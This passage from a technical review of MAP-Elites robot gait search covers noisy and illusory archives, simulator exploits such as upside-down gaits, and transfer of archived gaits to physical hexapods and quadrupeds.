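To isolate the effect of diversity pressure, an experiment would have to turn it on and off while keeping the robot, controller, mutations, fitness function and number of trials the same. No rule should end a trial when the robot flips. Selection for speed should be turned on and off independently, which gives four versions of the search.

| Version | Diversity pressure | Pressure for speed | Gaits available as parents |
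|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | yes | yes | the fastest gait in each cell |
| New types only | yes | no | the first gait to reach each cell |
| Speed only | no | yes | the fastest 13,000 gaits found, whatever their type |
| Random sampling | no | no | none |

Every version should also record its trials in a separate archive, as Mouret and Clune did for an ordinary evolutionary search, so that the archives can be compared cell by cell.

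Classifying posture takes one extra measurement. With roll and pitch as the two tilt angles, the quantity

u = cos(roll) × cos(pitch)

is 1 for a level, upright robot, 0 for one on its side and −1 for one flat on its back. A robot that leans by 2 degrees scores almost 1, and one with a roll of 170 degrees scores −0.98, so u separates two gaits that the orientation descriptor can put in the same cell. A simple rule would call an elite upside down if u is negative for more than half of the trial.

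The most informative comparison is between MAP-Elites and the speed-only version in the cells that both fill. Cells that only MAP-Elites fills should be counted separately, because the pressure to find new types should have its largest effect there. The new-types-only version would show whether competition for speed removes upside-down gaits or improves them.

Statistical tests should treat each run, rather than each gait, as one observation, because thousands of elites in one archive may descend from a single flipped ancestor. Twenty runs of each version would be enough to detect a large effect. For example, if the fastest gait were upside down in 14 runs of one version and 5 of another, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 8 to 5 would be inconclusive.

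The experiment would take 80 runs, a fifth as many as Pouroullis and colleagues completed. It would not detect a robot that stays upright but slides because of an error in the simulated contact physics.

A smaller study could start from Brych and Cully's public code, repeat their 20 long open-loop runs for each algorithm, and record u. This would replace "quite often" with a number and give the share of upside-down gaits in the 20 MAP-Elites archives.

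## Repeating the simulation: how much of an archive is luck

The speeds and cells compared so far were recorded during the search. If the simulated trials involve any randomness, those records are too favorable, because each cell keeps the best of many single trials.

Suppose a gait has a true speed of 0.20 meters per second, and each trial adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The search repeatedly produces copies with the same true speed, and the cell stores the highest reading. The last column shows how often a gait with a true speed of 0.25, tested once, would beat the average stored reading.

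| Copies tested | Average stored speed | Chance that the better gait wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 m/s | 84% |
| 10 | 0.28 m/s | 30% |
| 100 | 0.33 m/s | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.36 m/s | 1% |

After 1,000 copies, the recorded speed is about 80 percent too high, and a gait that is really 25 percent faster will almost never replace the recorded one.

Averaging N trials of each controller shrinks the error to 0.05/√N, or about 0.009 with 32 trials. The same 1,000 trials then cover only 31 copies, the best of which averages about 0.22 meters per second, so the faster gait nearly always wins. However, the search tries only 1/32 as many controllers.

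Luck can also put a gait in the wrong cell. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that walks on four legs but appears to use three because of a sensor error. Its gait displaces the real three-legged gaits from their cell because none of them is as fast. If the robot later lost a leg, the archive would have no working gait in the cell the robot most needed.

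A gait whose foot contact varies from trial to trial has an advantage over a steady one because it can win several cells instead of one. Flageat and Cully cite earlier work showing that MAP-Elites favors erratic gaits for this reason.

### Illusory and corrected archives

An archive is illusory if re-testing does not confirm its recorded scores or cells. To correct it, researchers evaluate every elite many more times, take the average or median of its fitness and descriptor, and enter the elites into an empty archive under the usual rules. The next table shows this correction for an invented archive with five levels of foot contact, one of them empty.

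| Elite | Recorded contact and speed | Contact and speed after many trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 25%, 0.36 m/s | 25%, 0.20 m/s | keeps its cell with a lower score |
| Q | 50%, 0.30 m/s | 75%, 0.28 m/s | moves to another cell |
| R | 75%, 0.33 m/s | 75%, 0.22 m/s | loses its cell to Q |
| S | 0%, 0.15 m/s | 25%, 0.12 m/s | moves and loses to P |

Coverage falls from four cells to two, and the QD-score from 1.14 to 0.48. The usual measure of the damage is

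QD-score loss = (recorded QD-score − corrected QD-score) / recorded QD-score,

which here is 58 percent.

Early studies used 50 repeats per elite. In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully tried between 16 and 16,384 and found that the estimates hardly improved beyond 512. They use the median, although the average did about as well. Either can mislead if the same gait produces two distinct patterns. For example, if a robot drags its left foot in half of its trials and its right foot in the other half, its average contact pattern matches none of the trials.

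### How much disappears

The same study compared MAP-Elites with several noise-handling methods on four simulated tasks, using archives of 1,024 cells.

| Task | What the descriptor records | Where the randomness comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with eight joints | final position of the gripper | error added to the recorded fitness and position |
| Hexapod | position after five seconds | error added to the recorded fitness and position |
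| Two-legged walker | share of time each foot is on the ground | small changes to the starting joint angles and speeds |
| Four-legged "ant" | position after five seconds | larger changes to the starting joint angles and speeds |

Each algorithm could run 256 to 16,384 trials per generation (one round of breeding and testing) for up to 3,000 generations. The largest runs therefore used up to 49 million trials, a little more than the 2015 hexapod search did.

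MAP-Elites had the highest QD-score loss of all the methods on every task, but Flageat and Cully show the size of the losses only in graphs and do not report coverage losses. An archive filled with random controllers lost significantly less QD-score on every task except the ant. On the walker, its corrected QD-score was higher than that of MAP-Elites. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites tests many similar solutions until one scores well by luck, while random sampling tries a new solution each time. Comparing recorded scores therefore favors MAP-Elites when trials are noisy.

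In *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020), Flageat and Cully added random errors to a mathematical test function, a simulated arm and a simulated hexapod. Fewer than 20 percent of the elites in the MAP-Elites archives were in the right cell. Their own method, Deep-Grid, misjudged only about 20 percent of cells. It keeps up to 50 solutions in each cell and lets any new solution replace one at random, so a lucky score doesn't keep a solution in the archive indefinitely.

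The 20 percent figure depends heavily on cell size. In a 100 by 100 grid covering a unit square, each cell is 0.01 wide. With an error of 0.01 in each direction, a single reading lands in the right cell only about 14 percent of the time, even without selection for luck. The same error would hardly matter in an archive with five levels per dimension.

For gaits sorted by foot contact, the best numbers come from *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*. It re-evaluated each solution 1,024 times and reports a probability score. This score adds up, over all filled cells, the chance that a new trial of the stored solution lands in its corrected cell. For MAP-Elites on the walker, the median score was 19.75 out of a possible 1,024. Another score in the same comparison implies that at least 358 cells were filled, so the average chance was at most about

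19.75 / 358 ≈ 5.5 percent.

The bound is approximate because the two scores are separate medians over ten runs. The walker's archive has 32 levels per foot, so a change of about three percentage points in ground contact can move a gait to another cell. Many of these gaits may therefore look much the same in each trial but land in a different cell. The 2015 hexapod archive had levels 25 points apart, so ground contact would be able to vary far more without changing a gait's cell.

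### Making stored gaits repeatable

*Don't Bet on Luck Alone* also introduced the Archive Reproducibility Improvement Algorithm (ARIA), which works in two phases to alter the solutions in a finished archive until they behave more consistently.

1. For each solution, ARIA finds the cell that matches its average descriptor. It then tests thousands of slightly altered copies and ranks them. Copies inside the cell rank above copies outside it. Those inside are ordered by fitness, and those outside by their distance from the cell's center. ARIA shifts the solution towards the better copies and repeats the process up to 100 times.
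2. ARIA then picks an empty cell next to a filled one, starts from the neighbor's solution and optimizes it for the empty cell in the same way. It continues until it has tried every cell.

The table compares corrected archives from MAP-Elites with those from ARIA runs that started from a MAP-Elites archive. Both had the same total budget. The maximum score is 1,024.

| Task | QD-score, MAP-Elites | QD-score, ARIA | Probability score, MAP-Elites | Probability score, ARIA |
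|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 506 | 722 | 319 | 653 |
| Walker | 67 | 81 | 20 | 562 |
| Ant | 118 | 766 | 13 | 454 |

ARIA raised the coverage of the corrected archives it started from by at least 50 percent on all three tasks. On the walker, the QD-score improved much less than the consistency. The corrected MAP-Elites archive had more gaits with a fitness above 900 than ARIA's, probably because ARIA prioritizes landing in the right cell over speed. When ARIA started from a single optimized gait instead, the walker's QD-score rose to 248.

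ARIA needs about 410,000 trials per cell (4,096 × 100) to achieve these gains on the arm and the ant. At that rate, the 15,625 cells of the hexapod archive would take 6.4 billion trials, 160 times as many as the original search.

It may also be impossible for a gait to be both very fast and very consistent. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (Flageat, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that let the user decide how much fitness to give up for consistency. On the walker, the rule allowed a loss of up to 260 fitness points if the standard deviation of the descriptor fell by at least 0.04. A gait that scores 1,800 with a deviation of 0.05 would then replace one that scores 2,000 with a deviation of 0.10. These methods produced better corrected archives than earlier methods on the walker and the hexapod, though the paper gives the scores only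 in graphs. The improvement was a surprise, since the methods were meant to respect the user's preference. The likely reason is that some consistent but slower gaits are useful ancestors that a search for fitness alone discards.

Testing every newcomer many times has the opposite problem of rejecting unreliable gaits that could have led to reliable ones. *Extract-QD Framework* avoids this by admitting newcomers after only one or two trials and using a quarter of the evaluation budget to re-test elites. Each cell also holds up to seven reserves in case its elite turns out to belong elsewhere. The method matched or beat the best existing method on every task tested. Of the approaches described here, it looks the most practical for a large gait archive because the computation it needs does not grow with the number of cells.

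### Do extreme cells lose more?

Unintended gaits should be most common at the edges of an archive, so it would be useful to know whether lucky results are also most common there. None of these studies counts losses by position in the archive. They print archives as colored grids, usually from a single run, and readers can see gaps in the grids but cannot reliably estimate a loss rate from them.

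Flageat and Cully suggest that erratic solutions reach the ant's hard-to-reach cells more easily. They propose this to explain the poor consistency of random sampling on that task, but did not test it separately. The arm's archive is certain to lose some cells at its edge, because a reading error can place the gripper slightly beyond the arm's reach, and any cell entirely beyond that reach must be empty after correction.

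Foot contact can't fall below zero, so the result depends on whether the correction uses averages or medians. Suppose a gait has no foot contact in 90 percent of its trials and 50 percent contact in the rest. Its average is 5 percent, which is above the lowest of the walker's 32 levels, but its median is 0. The gait would therefore stay at the edge of the archive if corrected by medians, but not if corrected by averages.

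A robot that flips onto its back in every trial stays in the lowest level under both methods. Correction may therefore remove lucky upright gaits from the edge but leave the upside-down ones, raising the share of unintended gaits there.

### Gaits that repeat perfectly

Repeating trials in the same simulator reveals which gaits scored well by luck, but not which ones exploit flaws in the simulator. Brych and Cully used deterministic simulations, so their upside-down hexapod would cover exactly the same distance in every repeat, and a whole archive of such gaits would have a QD-score loss of zero.

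A loss of zero does not prove that a gait is reliable. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* randomized only the robot's starting joint angles, and it included a version with no randomness, in which every joint started at zero. In that version, a gait that works only from that exact position would pass any number of repeats, but the robot might fall if one joint started a degree off.

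Repeating a simulation from random starting positions can expose some simulator exploits as well as lucky scores. If an exploit works only when two body parts touch at a precise angle, small changes to the starting position will often prevent it and lower the gait's median score. But an error that gives the robot too much grip will help it from almost any starting position, so repeated trials probably won't expose it.

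Selecting for consistency might favor some unintended gaits. A robot on its back cannot fall over, so its behavior may vary less than that of a fast upright walker. ARIA would make such a gait more dependable. Its second phase also tries to fill every empty cell, including those that no intended gait can reach. An experiment could check whether correction favors these gaits by recording each elite's posture before and after it, on a task that continues after a fall.

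The 2024 study by Flageat and colleagues distinguishes reproducibility from robustness. A reproducible gait behaves the same way in repeated trials under the same conditions. Robustness is a harder test because the gait must still work when conditions such as friction change. When Templier and colleagues changed the strength of the simulated motors and re-tested their archives, coverage fell by roughly 5 to 10 percentage points each time. Some of the lost gaits may have depended on the stronger motors, and others may have been lucky the first time. Re-testing the same archives with unchanged motors would show how much of the drop was due to luck.

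## Testing archived gaits on physical robots

Testing gaits on a physical robot can expose simulator errors that repeated simulation does not, because a gait that depends on those errors will fail on a real floor. Physical trials are slow, so researchers have tested only small parts of their archives this way.

### A four-legged robot without an archive

A search for a single gait gives a baseline for how large the reality gap can be. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits in simulation for a small quadruped with eight motors and a controller with only two adjustable numbers. They selected for distance covered in ten seconds, then ran the best gait on the robot. Over ten runs, the best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm in reality. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 mm, more than their average, so some gaits probably transferred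 fairly well while others barely moved the robot.

Mouret and colleagues give two main reasons why some gaits behaved differently on the physical robot than in simulation. The simulator could not reproduce slipping accurately, which affected gaits that relied on complicated foot contact. Gaits that kept the robot off balance were also hard to simulate, because small errors grow quickly in an unstable movement.

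Because only two numbers varied, the researchers could map the whole search space with 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, where the robot traveled far, but the real map seemed to have only one. Many controllers still covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a working gait, but it was badly wrong about some of the gaits it scored highest. An archive that kept gaits from all four peaks would have included some that worked and many that did not.

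The transferability approach uses a few trials on the physical robot to estimate, from a gait's simulated behavior, how closely the robot would match the simulation. For the quadruped, the estimate depended on distance covered, average body height and final heading. Every 20 generations, the program chose the gait that differed most from the rest of the population, and the researchers ran it on the robot. The program then compared the real path with the simulated one and updated its estimates. The search selected for gaits that traveled far and were predicted to match the simulation closely.

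Mouret and colleagues argue that learning when a simulator fails is easier than building a better one. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground. A limit on body height is enough to identify those gaits, even if nobody knows what is wrong with the contact physics.

Cully and Mouret (2013), in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*, summarize the quadruped's results with and without this estimate.

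| Search | Distance in simulation | Distance on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 1.29 m | 0.41 m |
| Distance and transferability | 1.19 m | 1.09 m |

The second search needed only 11 real trials. It reduced the simulated distance by 8 percent but made the real distance 2.7 times as long. However, the estimate only measures agreement between simulation and reality, so it would not penalize an unintended gait that works equally well in both.

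### An archive built with 60 real trials

Cully and Mouret used the same idea to build an archive for a hexapod. Their algorithm, TBR-Evolution (Transferability-based Behavioral Repertoire Evolution), was a forerunner of MAP-Elites. It sorts gaits by where the robot ends up after three seconds, so the archive lets the robot walk in many directions. The search favors gaits that reach new places, leave the robot facing along its path, and have a small predicted distance between their simulated and real endpoints.

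The archive has no fixed grid. A gait enters if it ends far enough from the gaits already stored, whatever its predicted error, much as any gait can enter an empty cell in MAP-Elites. A gait can also replace its nearest neighbor. If its predicted error is below 5 cm, it can do so by finishing at a better angle. Otherwise, it needs a smaller predicted error than the neighbor's.

Cully and Mouret first ran the algorithm entirely in simulation, with the transferability term switched off. Most of the stored gaits finished at nearly the right angle. The exceptions were far from the starting point or directly to the robot's sides. Nearby positions to the side require a tighter turn than this controller can make. Cully and Mouret report that most gaits in these regions exploited simulator inaccuracies to make movements that would be impossible in reality.

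This seems to be the clearest published report of simulator exploits in an archive of gaits. It also fits the argument that exploits should collect where intended gaits are impossible or hard to find. But the algorithm was not MAP-Elites, and the report is only a general remark, with no count or description of any individual gait. The accounts of Sims's swimmers and the vibrating soft robots are much more detailed.

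For the physical experiment, Cully and Mouret turned on the transferability term. Each search lasted 3,000 generations, with one trial on the robot every 50 generations, and took about two and a half hours. They ran the search five times and obtained a median of 375 gaits per archive. They tested 30 gaits from each archive on the robot. The median error was 13.5 cm, for gaits meant to travel between 20 and 60 cm. Some of that error came from the robot's position estimates and its loose joints.

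The experiments on this robot compared TBR-Evolution with a search for one gait that reaches one chosen target. Both methods used the transferability term, and there was no comparison archive built without it, so the quadruped still provides the only direct test of what the term contributes.

| Search | Real trials per gait | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| TBR-Evolution | 2 | 13.5 cm |
| Single target | 2 | 23.4 cm |
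| Single target | 8 | 15.6 cm |
| Single target | 14 | 10.6 cm |
| Single target | 20 | 4.5 cm |

The figure of two trials per gait for TBR-Evolution is the 60 real trials divided by the 30 gaits tested afterwards. With five runs per method, none of the differences from TBR-Evolution is statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that a real trial of one gait helps the program evaluate others.

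The error of 13.5 cm is probably lower than a random sample of the archive would give. Cully and Mouret divided the space around the robot into 30 areas and tested the gait with the best predicted match in each. The areas also left out the robot's sides and the most distant positions, where the simulated archive had its exploits. The program rated the edges of the physical archives and some patches inside them as unreliable. Cully and Mouret concluded that 100 to 150 gaits in a typical archive, or 27 to 40 percent, were usable.

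### The 2015 hexapod trials

The 2015 experiment left out the transferability term. Cully and colleagues built their MAP-Elites archives entirely in simulation, and the robot corrected the predictions as it tried gaits. They call this method Intelligent Trial and Error. They tested each of eight archives five times in each of six conditions, for a total of 240 runs. The hand-designed gait in the last column moves the legs in two groups of three.

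| Condition | Median speed with archived gaits | Speed of the hand-designed gait |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.32 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.24 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.22 m/s | 0.03 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.21 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.17 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.30 m/s | 0.12 m/s |

The undamaged robot is the most informative test of the simulator because it is the one the simulator modeled. Its fastest simulated gaits reached about 0.40 meters per second, and the real robot reached about 80 percent of that speed, compared with 32 percent for the quadruped. But the comparison favors the hexapod, which tried a median of three gaits and kept the best, while each quadruped search had only one attempt.

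### How the robot picks gaits and corrects its predictions

The robot begins with the simulated speed of every archived gait as its prediction. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the gait with the highest predicted speed, after adding a small bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain.
2. Walk with that gait for five seconds and measure the distance.
3. Replace the prediction for that gait with the measured speed, and adjust the predictions for gaits with similar foot contact.
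4. Stop if the best measured speed is at least 90 percent of the highest prediction in the archive.

Cully and colleagues also ended a run after 20 trials, which happened in only 2 of the 240 runs.

After the first trial, the adjustment in step 3 is approximately

new prediction = old prediction + k × (measured speed − predicted speed of the tested gait).

The weight k is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 as another gait's foot contact becomes less similar. In this example, the fastest gait in simulation has a predicted speed of 0.40 meters per second but reaches only 0.10 on the robot. The next table shows the effect on three other gaits, each differing from the tested gait in one leg's duty factor. The speeds are invented, but the weights follow from Cully and colleagues' settings.

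| Gait | Difference in duty factor | k | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested gait | 0 | 1 | 0.40 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| B | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.36 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| C | 1 | 0.06 | 0.35 m/s | 0.33 m/s |

The robot would try gait C next, although the simulator ranked it last. If C reached 0.31 meters per second, the run would end, because no other gait has a higher predicted speed.

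A fast simulator exploit therefore wastes one trial, or about eight seconds including setup and measurement. If similar gaits rely on the same error, their predicted speeds fall too, and the robot may never try them, although they remain in the archive. The drawback is that a gait that doesn't rely on the error also drops in the ranking if its foot contact is similar.

The number of trials gives some information about the top of the archive. A run ends after one trial if the first gait reaches at least 90 percent of its simulated speed. Yet about 95 percent of the undamaged runs took two trials or more, so the fastest simulated gait nearly always fell short by over a tenth. (Each archive always starts with the same gait, so the 40 undamaged runs tested only eight different first choices.)

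About 95 percent of the runs with the undamaged robot ended within five trials. If a strong simulator bug had filled the archives with gaits that failed in reality, the robot would have needed many more trials or ended up with a much slower gait. Such a widespread exploit is therefore unlikely in these archives.

### Most of the archive remains untested

The eight archives held about 104,000 gaits in total. With a limit of 20 trials per run, the 240 runs could have included at most 4,800 trials. Based on the median number of trials in each condition, the total was probably about 1,500. The robot therefore tried less than 5 percent of the stored gaits, and probably closer to 1 percent.

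Only about 120 of those trials used the undamaged robot. When a damaged robot walks more slowly than its archive predicts, the cause may be the missing leg rather than the simulator.

The untested gaits also differ from the tested ones, because the robot first tries the gaits with the highest predicted speed. These trials can expose a bug that makes a gait look very fast, but they will usually miss a weaker bug that lets a poor gait keep a cell where nothing better exists. Diversity pressure should encourage this weaker kind of exploit.

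Cully and colleagues' simulated damage tests do not fill this gap, because they used the same simulator. If false ground contact makes a gait fast on six simulated legs, it may also help on five, and the gait would then look like a successful recovery.

Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues gave their physical hexapod a task that required more varied movements. The damaged robot had to walk to a series of targets in an arena with obstacles, so it chose movements based on where they were predicted to take it. After each movement, it corrected its predictions of position and heading. The robot recovered most of its ability to walk, but many movements may have gone untested because it still chose those it predicted would be useful.

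A better check of the simulator would be to run an undamaged robot through the random sample of 100 gaits suggested earlier. At eight seconds each, the trials would take about 13 minutes, plus time to turn the robot upright after a fall. Extra trials of gaits from cells with very little foot contact would show whether exploits are more common there.

### False distances from flipped robots

Physical trials can also have measurement exploits. Cully and colleagues' hexapod usually estimated its distance accurately. On 40 gaits, the typical estimate was 2.2 percent below the distance the researchers measured by hand. The exceptions included the false readings from flipped robots mentioned earlier, so the researchers set any distance below zero or above two meters to zero.

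Without this filter, the robot could have chosen a flipped gait because of the error. Suppose a gait has a predicted speed of 0.35 meters per second, but the robot flips over and the software reports that it traveled 3 meters in five seconds. That is 0.6 meters per second, faster than anything in the archive. The result would satisfy the stopping rule, and the robot would select the gait as its best even though it was lying on its back.

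A false reading of 3 meters backward would instead make the algorithm lower its predictions for similar gaits by almost three times as much as it should. The measured speed would be 0.95 meters per second below the prediction, whereas a robot that did not move at all would be only 0.35 below it.

The robot was searching only for speed at that stage, so one bad reading would have been enough to cause this potential exploit, even without a simulator error or diversity pressure.

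The filter is sensible but can miss errors. A false reading of 1.5 meters would pass and look like a good result. The upper limit is equivalent to 0.40 meters per second, about the speed of the fastest simulated gaits, so a physical gait faster than those could have scored zero. That probably happened rarely, if ever, since 95 percent of the undamaged runs ended with a speed of 0.36 meters per second or less.

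### Learning without a simulator

Some newer methods avoid simulator exploits by learning on the robot from the start. In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023) built an archive for a 3D-printed quadruped in two hours. This may be the first quality-diversity search run directly on a physical walking robot. They call it the first on a physical robot of any kind, but Mouret and Clune had already run one on a soft arm.

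The robot tries a few random gaits and uses the results to train neural networks that predict its movements. The program then uses these predictions to search for new gaits and picks ones that should be safe and different from those already stored. Every chosen gait has to run on the robot before it can enter the main archive. The search can still exploit errors in the learned predictions, but doing so wastes a real trial rather than producing a false record.

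The method also reduces the effect of luck. If the robot uses a stored gait again to return to its training area, the program updates the gait's record:

new score = 0.2 × old score + 0.8 × latest score.

Repeating a gait once on the robot removes 80 percent of the part of its score that was due to luck, and repeating it twice removes 96 percent. Repeats update the gait's descriptor in the same way, so a gait in the wrong archive cell can move to another. Gaits that the robot never repeats keep their original scores.

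Smith and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary MAP-Elites, running each four times. The full method averaged about 600 real trials, while MAP-Elites averaged about 100 before the robot walked out of the permitted area and ended the experiment. MAP-Elites produced a worse archive, but because it had fewer trials, the comparison is weak evidence of how good its gaits would be after the same number.

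Even 600 trials is a tiny search compared with the 40 million behind each 2015 archive. If one controller in 100,000 showed some strange behavior, 600 random trials would have a 0.6 percent chance of finding it, while 40 million would almost certainly find it. A hardware archive may therefore contain fewer rare exploits simply because the search was shorter.

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a commercial quadruped, the Unitree A1, with five hours of data from the real robot. Their method, URSA, trains one controller that can perform many gaits. A neural network learns the descriptor by compressing the joint angles and body height into two numbers, so the researchers do not have to choose which differences between gaits matter. After damage, the robot selects a gait with the 2015 trial-and-error procedure. URSA outperformed the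 comparison methods in three of five kinds of real damage, though with only two runs per method.

Much quality-diversity work in robotics still relies on simulation. In *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026), a language model proposes the descriptor and fitness function for a robot arm, and the skill search runs in the Genesis simulator. Automating those choices could save a lot of work, but it does not protect the search from simulator errors.

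### The exploits that remain

Learning on the robot removes simulator exploits but not flaws in the scoring. URSA's reward for walking forward illustrates this:

reward for movement = 5 × forward speed − 0.5 × sideways speed − 0.5 × turning speed.

If the three terms are on similar scales, a robot that drifts sideways as fast as it walks forward loses only a tenth of its reward. Grillotti and colleagues report that their robot learned gaits that strayed from a straight line, and they attribute this to the weak penalties. These gaits are unintended but physically real, and more trials on the robot would not eliminate them.

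Elbow walking is also physically possible, so real-world learning could find it on any robot that can flip over and push itself along on its back.

Both hardware projects discourage gaits in which the robot walks on its back. Smith and colleagues limited how far the hips could turn, partly to reduce the risk of the robot ending up upside down. URSA rewards speed only while the robot is upright, and it never adds states that fail the same posture test to its repertoire. These precautions are sensible for an expensive machine, but they mean that neither experiment can show how often a robot filling its own archive without them would learn to walk on its back.
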